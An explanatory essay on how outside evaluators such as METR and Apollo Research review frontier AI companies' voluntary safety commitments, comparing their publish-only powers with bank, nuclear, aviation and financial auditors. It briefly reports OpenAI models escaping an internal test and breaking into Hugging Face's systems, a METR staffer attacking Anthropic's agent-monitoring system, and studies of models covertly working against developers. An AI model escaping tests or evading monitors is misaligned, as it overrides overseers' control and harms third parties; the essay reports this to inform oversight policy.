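# Third-party review of voluntary AI safety commitments: what evaluators can and cannot achieve without sanctions

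## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the organisations that review them

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call them frontier AI companies. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, and hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises to take safety measures that no law requires. A company that breaks one, or rewrites it before a product launch, usually answers to no regulator.

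Checking whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments falls largely to outside organisations known as evaluators. They test the companies' models or examine their safety practices, and some publish what they find. Until recently they did nearly all of this work from outside the companies, with whatever access each company chose to give. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators inside, with access like that of their own employees. Evaluators might see more as a result, but the promise gave them no power to fine a company, block a release or order a change.

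### From the White House commitments to risk reports

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the first prominent set of voluntary AI safety commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies intended the commitments to last until legislation covered the same ground, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

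OpenAI also pledged that summer to devote a fifth of its computing resources to safety work. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left the company in 2024, said it had not kept the pledge, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, then reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether OpenAI had kept it, since only the company knew how it divided its computing power.

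In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a document explaining what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The companies also agreed to explain what role, if any, outsiders played in assessing their risks and whether they followed their own rules.

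The resulting documents, called safety frameworks, are published policies on which dangerous capabilities or risks a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic had already issued one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. A framework typically sorts models into levels of danger and attaches precautions to each. For example, OpenAI's Astra was the first model the company placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, and OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

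The frameworks are looser on outside review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the relevant passages. Anthropic's policy provides for testing by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same two words, and OpenAI's refers to working with third parties "when available and feasible". This wording lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate or feasible, so a company could skip it altogether without clearly breaking its commitment.

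Risk reports are a more recent addition. A risk report is a company's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose at a given date. Anthropic issued one, with redactions, in August 2026. Reviewers of a framework check whether the company did what it said it would do, while reviewers of a risk report must judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, which can be hard to settle even with access to every document.

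By 2026, AI safety commitments were no longer entirely voluntary. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the European Union's AI Act has, since August 2025, required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The Act's accompanying code of practice requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that in the United States, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

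The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which may give officials access for up to 30 days. Axios describes this framework as voluntary too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House would prefer that the industry find ways to police itself. One official told Curi that companies worried about their own models "have every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

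### Who the evaluators are

Few organisations do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in California, has so far done the most to review frontier companies from the inside. It is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete unaided, and it also tests whether companies' safeguards work. Curi reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies.

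Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in deception by AI models. At OpenAI, it is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would catch them, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, the attempt to infer what a model is computing from its internal activity. Its findings at OpenAI will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The comparison is fair, because an evaluator that reports mainly to the company may make models safer but tells the public little about whether the company keeps its promises.

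SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone cause a biological disaster. Faculty is a commercial AI company in London that the consultancy Accenture bought in January 2026. It leads the evaluation work that Anthropic has arranged with Accenture.

Governments also have their own evaluators. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Although they are public bodies, they have often relied, like private evaluators, on developers' consent for access to models. The American institute got early access to OpenAI's next model in 2024 because OpenAI offered it.

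Before 2026, evaluators mostly did fairly narrow testing. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the company lets the evaluator query a version of the model before release through an API, the interface that software developers use, sometimes with the usual safeguards removed. This testing can show what a model is capable of, but it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally, whether anyone monitors it there, or what happens when an alarm goes off. Many of the companies' commitments concern these internal practices.

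In earlier years, people had become unsure whether METR was an auditor or planned to become one. METR responded that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It intended to run evaluations and design test protocols that governments or other auditors could carry out. The confusion is understandable, because a company could let METR try out a model, mention this when it released the model, and leave readers with the impression that somebody had inspected the company.

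### The summer and autumn of 2026

METR's role began to change in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier company's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents.

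An accident prompted the next review. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into its production systems. The intruder proved to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating. Members of Congress called for hearings and complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs.

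The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but it alarmed people well outside OpenAI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought it a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar though milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

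The essay proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", meaning access comparable to that of the company's own staff who assess the same risks. A company can do this without anyone else's agreement, and Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess how models behave during and after training. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, though METR had once stressed that it provided no oversight. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments, so both depend on others agreeing.

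Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it an hour later, Altman followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct that evening. Only Altman's reply contained a matching pledge. In the post, which Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", and added that there would be more to share soon.

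That is very little text for such a large commitment, and accounts of it soon diverged. Constantin says Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. The post mentions none of these, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) attributes the offices, badges and laptops to Amodei's proposal. Altman may have said more elsewhere. But if reporters disagreed within two weeks about what he had promised, an evaluator would have had trouble deciding whether OpenAI had delivered it.

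Both companies then began to carry out their pledges. Anthropic announced within days that it would embed evaluators from Accenture, and it later added METR staff. OpenAI said on 22 September that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, and on 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By then the White House had drawn up an accord with the industry that encouraged similar steps. Critics thought OpenAI's programme was much narrower than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

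People disagree about why the companies made these offers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes Anthropic's conduct to a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it so as not to lose staff or customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Berkowitz suggests that, with midterm elections 51 days away and legislators eager to act, a public show of restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the whole arrangement. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the rules is also winning the race.

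The companies' motives matter less if their promises hold regardless, but critics have the stronger case on whether they do. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill", which he thought insufficient. Amodei does not want to rely on goodwill for long either. His first essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and his second proposed legislation that would include such evaluators.

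For now, an evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI is there because the company agreed to have it. The evaluator's tasks in Amodei's essay are to verify, report and help assess, and none of these would let it stop a training run or penalise a broken promise. If it discovers a broken promise, it can tell the company, and it can tell the public once the company has had the chance to remove confidential material. Its strongest power is to publish its findings, so it is a publish-only reviewer. What can such a reviewer achieve, especially when the company would rather not act on those findings?

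## The difference between publishing a finding and imposing a consequence

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research and development. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could publish this finding, but it could not make Anthropic accept it, respond to it or change anything.

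### The steps of enforcement

Review, verification and enforcement are different activities, though people often use the words as if they meant much the same. Reviewing a company means examining evidence about it and forming a judgement. Verification is narrower and means trying to establish whether a particular claim is true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Enforcement means making somebody comply with a rule or penalizing them for breaking it.

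*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. An audit could meet that definition even if the company ignored every finding. The paper does propose a sanction, but for bad auditors. A new body, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could revoke their accreditation.

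Enforcement takes four steps:

1. Somebody sets a standard.
2. Somebody detects a breach.
3. A body with recognised authority decides that the breach occurred.
4. A consequence follows.

In speeding cases, the legislature sets the limit, a police officer detects the breach, and a court decides the case and imposes the fine. Few inspectors in any industry do all of these jobs.

A reviewer that can only publish its findings has little control over the standard it judges a company against. The company writes its own safety framework, and the reviewer can point out that a passage is vague or recommend a stricter one. If the company later loosens the passage, the reviewer can object, but the looser wording becomes the standard.

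Such a reviewer is best at detection. METR's staff know how AI models fail and may see evidence that no journalist or legislator will see. The more the reviewer had to take on trust, the less readers can rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which they consider technically and organisationally out of reach for now. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

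A reviewer can judge whether a breach occurred, and may well be better qualified to do so than any court. But a decision is authoritative only if the losing side has to treat it as settled. Anthropic can read METR's view of its threshold and keep its own view, leaving the public with two opinions to choose between.

A reviewer without the power to sanction can publish findings about a company but cannot impose consequences on it. Employees, customers or legislators may react to the findings, and the company may change its behavior because it expects them to. But no rule obliges them to react, so the effect on the company depends on who reads the report and how much they care.

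### A ladder of powers

Charnock and colleagues list industries in which inspectors already work on site, including banking, nuclear power, meat production and international nuclear safeguards. These inspectors work in much the same way as METR's team at Anthropic, but their powers are very different. The table below lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Who has it | Legal basis | What an adverse finding leads to |
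|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Goodfire, for most of its work at OpenAI | Contract | OpenAI's researchers learn of it |
| Publication | METR at Anthropic | Contract | The public learns of it, apart from any redacted details |
| Publication, plus a right to a reply | US National Transportation Safety Board | 49 U.S.C. §§ 1131 and 1135 | The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days |
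| A certificate that others require | Auditors of listed US companies | Securities Exchange Act of 1934; Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | The company's accounts fail the filing rules |
| Escalation to a body that must respond | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Safeguards agreements; Article XII of the agency's statute | The agency's board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council |
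| Power to order, fine or block | US bank examiners, through their agency | 12 U.S.C. §§ 481 and 1818 | The agency can issue orders, fine the bank and remove its officers |
| Power to order, fine or block | US resident nuclear inspectors, through their agency | 10 C.F.R. § 50.70; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The agency can fine the operator or suspend its licence |
| Power to order, fine or block | US meat inspectors | Federal Meat Inspection Act, 21 U.S.C. § 603 onwards | The inspector can condemn the carcass or stop the line |

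METR's early work amounted to private advice. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement from the organisation, describes its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, conducted under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic still keeps some evaluators in a similar position. It now sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need the company's approval before they publish anything, according to a report for a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

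METR worked under a veto until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers of a report published under a veto cannot tell whether the company blocked other reports. METR could not publish such reviews without Anthropic's consent until the company gave up its veto in the terms it announced in October 2026.

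The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can enter accident sites, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, but it has no power to punish. Once it has determined the cause of an accident, it can only recommend changes. The powers to ground aircraft and fine airlines belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress gave the board's recommendations some extra weight by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to give written reasons for declining to adopt one. Congress also barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the investigation of causes separate from disputes over liability.

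Unlike METR, the board therefore has a legal right to information and a legal right to an answer from the department that regulates the industry. Neither right is a sanction, so governments could give both to AI evaluators without giving them the power to penalise anybody.

Escalation passes a finding to a body with more power to act on it. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they cannot order a government to do anything. They report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to its Board of Governors. If the board also finds non-compliance, it must call on the country to remedy it and must inform the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose binding sanctions, but it does not have to. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.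 The board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon.

So a duty to pass a finding upwards is useful only to the extent that the last body in the chain is willing to act. The same caution applies to the route that Charnock and colleagues recommend for AI. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response to each assessment, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. A concern would go to a government body only if those arrangements failed. Everyone involved before that last stage works for the company or helps to govern it, so the route could correct managers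 who are ignoring a problem but would do little if the company's leaders agreed to ignore it.

The inspectors with the strongest powers get them from the law. The owner of an American nuclear plant must provide office space for the government's resident inspectors and give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. AI companies now use almost the same words to describe employee-like access, but for a nuclear operator that access is a condition of its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs the inspectors, can also take the licence away. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

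Most of these inspectors cannot punish anyone themselves. A resident nuclear inspector or bank examiner finds the problem, and the agency decides what to do about it. Meat inspectors come closest to doing both. A slaughterhouse may not kill cattle or pigs for commercial sale unless a government inspector examines the animals, and the meat may not be sold until an inspector has passed it. An inspector who sees contamination can stop the production line at once. The plant must also close if the inspector stays away, because the law requires an inspector to be present for it to operate.

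### Why an auditor's adverse opinion hurts

Financial auditors resemble reviewers who can only publish. A company hires them to examine its books and publish an opinion, but they cannot fine the company or order it to change a figure. Yet companies work hard to avoid an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts as a whole do not fairly present the company's finances.

An auditor's adverse opinion has consequences because regulators, stock exchanges and lenders have already made rules that depend on what the auditor writes. A company listed on an American stock exchange must file audited accounts every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion. The exchange can then begin to remove the company's shares from trading. Bank loan agreements often require the borrower to supply audited accounts with a clean opinion, and a borrower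 that fails to do so may have to repay early.

As a result, adverse opinions on the accounts of large listed companies are very rare. The auditor tells the company privately what is wrong, and the company nearly always corrects the figures before publication. The auditor has most of its influence in that conversation, because both sides know what would follow an adverse opinion.

The auditors of many listed companies also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. This opinion can be adverse too, but the SEC accepts an annual report that contains one. Adverse opinions on controls appear every year, and the companies that receive them usually go on trading. Investors may mark the shares down, which is a real but uncertain cost. An adverse opinion gets a much weaker response when the SEC's acceptance of a filing does not depend on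 it.

An American auditor who finds a likely illegal act must also make sure that the company's audit committee knows about it. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and management fails to deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send that report to the SEC, whether or not the auditor also resigns. The client cannot use a confidentiality clause to prevent this.

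METR's opinions have no comparable rules behind them. If a large customer or an insurer refused to deal with an AI company that lacked a favourable METR report, METR would have similar influence to an auditor without gaining any new power of its own. Brundage and colleagues want something like this in government procurement, with departments buying AI systems only from audited companies. Such an arrangement would also give companies stronger reasons to press METR for lenient judgements, because its judgements would be far more valuable to them.

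### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and called this the key step for making promises about the pace of development verifiable. He wrote that the idea had a precedent in banking, "which sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees." The next month Anthropic made the comparison more specific. As 春夏冬 recounts the company's reasoning, banks know their own risks better than outsiders do, so supervisors station resident examiners inside the largest ones so that someone other than the bank can notice in advance when its risk-taking might threaten the public.

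Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Bank supervision addresses the same problem, since a bank cannot publish its customers' accounts either.

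The practical arrangements are also similar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic on company equipment. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models, reasoning that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with competitors and might accidentally reveal something.

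In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the comparison with bank supervision, arguing that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." A bank cannot opt out of supervision, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they become too troublesome. This knowledge could influence them even if Anthropic never threatens to do so. Gyges adds that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

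Gyges ranks this objection last and considers METR's social and financial ties to Anthropic a more serious problem. Authority matters more in the comparison with bank examiners, though, because cutting every tie to Anthropic would not give METR the power to issue orders, which an examiner's agency has even if the examiner has close friends at the bank.

Some of Gyges's claims go too far. The essay says that bank examiners send people to prison, when in fact they can refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, who have to prove it in court. Gyges also calls the comparison a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation. Amodei's sentence claims a precedent for placing outsiders among employees to verify what a company does, and that precedent is real. He did not write that METR would have a regulator's powers, and he has called for a law on embedded evaluators, which someone trying to sabotage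 regulation would be unlikely to do.

Still, a reader who hears "bank examiner" is likely to imagine someone the bank has to obey. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, and EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover funding, access and independence. Support in these areas would improve the reviews, but it would not create consequences for a company that receives a bad one.

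The comparison also tends to overstate what bank examiners achieve. A US Senate subcommittee later established that the JPMorgan Chase unit responsible for the "London Whale" trades exceeded its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. When the unit breached one important limit, the bank adopted a new formula that cut the measured risk roughly in half, so the trades no longer exceeded the limit. Dozens of government examiners were working inside the bank, but they did not intervene. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades, and American and British regulators then fined it $920 million.

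Inspectors inside a company can therefore miss even a breach that the company has recorded itself. Gyges doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could even keep a record of what Anthropic does with its thousands of employees, and six people with desks at Anthropic will have to choose carefully what to look at. Inspectors with strong powers also do not always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

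In detecting problems, METR and a team of bank examiners differ mainly in staff numbers and legal rights. They differ much more in what happens after they find a problem.

### The same finding at an AI company and at a bank

In one hypothetical case, an AI company's safety framework promises continuous monitoring whenever a model above a certain capability threshold runs inside the company. METR's embedded team discovers that one model passed the threshold in June and ran without monitoring until September. In another, a large American bank's policy limits how much money one trading desk may put at risk. A resident examiner discovers that the desk was over its limit from June to September and that nobody told the bank's risk managers. Both institutions have broken a rule they wrote for themselves.

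Both inspectors would probably find out the same way, by reading internal records and asking about something odd. If the staff become evasive, the examiner can question them under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs the examination commits a federal crime. METR's team can ask again and, if the company still refuses, tell the public that it did not get the access it needed, a right it keeps under the October terms at Anthropic.

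Each inspector also needs a standard to hold the institution to. METR has only the wording of the framework, so the company might reply that the threshold was a rough guide or that the model's score fell within the margin of error. Rewriting the framework might also help the company a good deal. The bank examiner can go beyond the bank's own policy, because federal law forbids "unsafe or unsound" banking practices. No statute sets the desk's limit, but leaving a serious breach of it in place for three months could count as an unsafe practice. Rewriting the policy in October would therefore not help the bank much.

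Both inspectors then raise the matter in private. METR speaks to the company's safety staff, who may switch the monitoring on the same day. The examiner speaks to the bank's managers and may send its board a formal notice that the matter requires attention. The board is expected to respond with a plan. Many findings at banks go no further. If both institutions cooperate, an observer might see little difference between the two cases so far.

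But suppose both deny having done anything wrong. The examiner's agency can serve the bank with formal charges. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, the head of the agency decides, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. Most banks agree to an order long before that because they can foresee the outcome. When the danger is urgent, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

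METR cannot take a company to a tribunal, so it publishes a report. Under terms like Anthropic's, the company cannot stop publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, and it makes the final decision about what falls into them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still give its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. In the imagined case, METR might have to report that a model ran without adequate monitoring for three months but leave out the logs that prove it, and the company could publish a rebuttal the same day.

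The bank now faces an order to repair its controls, and perhaps a fine for each day the breach lasted. The agency can remove the responsible executives and ban them from banking. If the bank ignores the order, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it.

The AI company faces bad publicity. It might repair its monitoring, dispute the report for months, weaken the promise in its framework, or decide not to renew METR's contract. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, but METR's report would not require the attorney general to open a case. Apollo Research, itself an embedded evaluator, warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development.

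METR does have one advantage over the examiner, which is that it can publish what it finds. If the AI company quietly switches its monitoring back on, METR can still tell the public that it was off. American law keeps the findings of bank examinations confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. The public usually learns of a problem only when the agency issues a formal order, which may come a year later or never. Depositors may therefore never hear that the bank's trading desk was over its limit if the bank quietly corrects this in October.

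## What makes a safety commitment possible to check

METR can report that an AI company broke a promise only if the wording makes clear what would break it. In the imagined case of the unmonitored model, the company had promised continuous monitoring above a capability threshold, so METR could check whether monitoring had ever stopped. If the company had promised only to take monitoring seriously, METR could have found the same three months without monitoring but could not have shown that they broke the promise.

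### Five conditions

A reviewer can check a commitment that meets five conditions:

1. The company names an action that somebody could see it take or fail to take.
2. It names a trigger, meaning the event or date that makes the action due.
3. It sets a deadline.
4. The action leaves evidence that someone outside the responsible team can inspect.
5. The company cannot easily rewrite the promise once it becomes inconvenient.

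Commitments in a single document can differ widely in how easy they are to check. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost no more to adopt.

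| Condition | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Make a significant effort to match a better safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Named action | Publishing a report with specified contents | An "effort", which could mean a new safeguard or a few meetings |
| Trigger | The date of the last report | Anthropic's own view that its evidence is strong |
| Deadline | Six months | None |
| Evidence | The report is on the company's website | Internal plans and budgets, if anyone kept them |
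| Limits on rewriting | The board must approve changes and Anthropic must publish them | The same |

Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes risk reports as often as it promised. It published its first in February 2026, so another was due by August, and it issued one that month. But an evaluator might not be able to tell whether the company had made a significant effort to match a competitor, even after a year inside it. Anthropic concedes that its commitments about competitors are "necessarily high-level and limited" and that it will often have to use its best judgement.

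A precise deadline is much less useful to a reviewer if the company decides when the countdown starts. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. A reviewer could easily show that Anthropic published 40 days after that determination, but would struggle to show that it should have made the determination in May rather than July.

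Companies can have good reasons to put off deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic saw this problem in its own earlier policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration.

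Some commitments are precise but can be checked only from inside the company. For example, Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. A journalist has no way to confirm that it did, but METR's staff at Anthropic could ask who received the report.

### How a compliance review would work

A reviewer can sometimes check a vague promise by breaking it into smaller ones. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, borrow a method from financial and security auditing. For each commitment, the company or a firm it hires identifies the outcome the commitment requires and lists controls, meaning specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In one of their examples, the controls for keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release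 include two named members of staff who monitor it, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls.

Homewood and colleagues also want companies to write clearer promises. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that the policy specify when the company must consult an expert. If a promise remains too vague, the reviewer can report that it could not tell whether the company had complied, which at least shows the company which wording to clarify.

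The method's obvious weakness is that the company has a large say in choosing the controls. It could choose five easy ones and pass them all.

Choosing a standard is one of six decisions in the design. The company also has to decide who reviews it, what evidence they see, what it discloses, what happens after a bad result and how often to repeat the exercise. Homewood and colleagues sketch three versions:

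| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and the models |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
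| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result to the public and a summary to governments, industry bodies and business customers | A summary to the public and detailed results to the same bodies |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any work | Certain work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain work waits until the company complies in a broader set of key areas |
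| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms appear in every version because they have long experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know a great deal about frontier AI but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper came out in May 2025.

The minimalist version of the review would tell the public almost nothing. Accountants would read the board minutes, and the company would announce that a review had happened, perhaps without the result. A company could pass because its paperwork was in order, even if it had never switched on the monitoring described there. Homewood and colleagues nonetheless think the leading companies could realistically start with a minimalist or more ambitious review, then build up to a more thorough one.

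The response to a breach is the most interesting of the six decisions for a reviewer who cannot impose sanctions, because a delay would hurt the company. But the company chooses in advance which work would be delayed and which areas count as key. Homewood and colleagues even allow the company to act only on the findings it agrees with, in which case it still decides for itself whether it has committed a breach.

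### Which companies have promised outside review

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the company did not mention the subject to 100% if its commitment was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher proposed each score, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

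Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with OpenAI one point behind. The median was 18%. On external audit and review, the scores were much further apart:

- G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%. It had promised annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework.
- Anthropic scored 75% for promising a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to procedures.
- OpenAI scored 50%. It had promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its framework.
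- Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

Internal audit was even rarer, and seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on it. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

SaferAI gave its highest mark for external audit to G42's framework, which it had helped to write, as the paper discloses. The scores also measure the wording of the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

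Anthropic's score applies to a policy it has since replaced, but the current version keeps the annual review and the same limit on what the review covers.

### Following the procedure and being safe

Under Anthropic's policy, the annual review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." It checks whether the company took the steps it promised, such as running a test or sending a report to the board, but not whether the risk is low. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews, and the review they propose covers only compliance.

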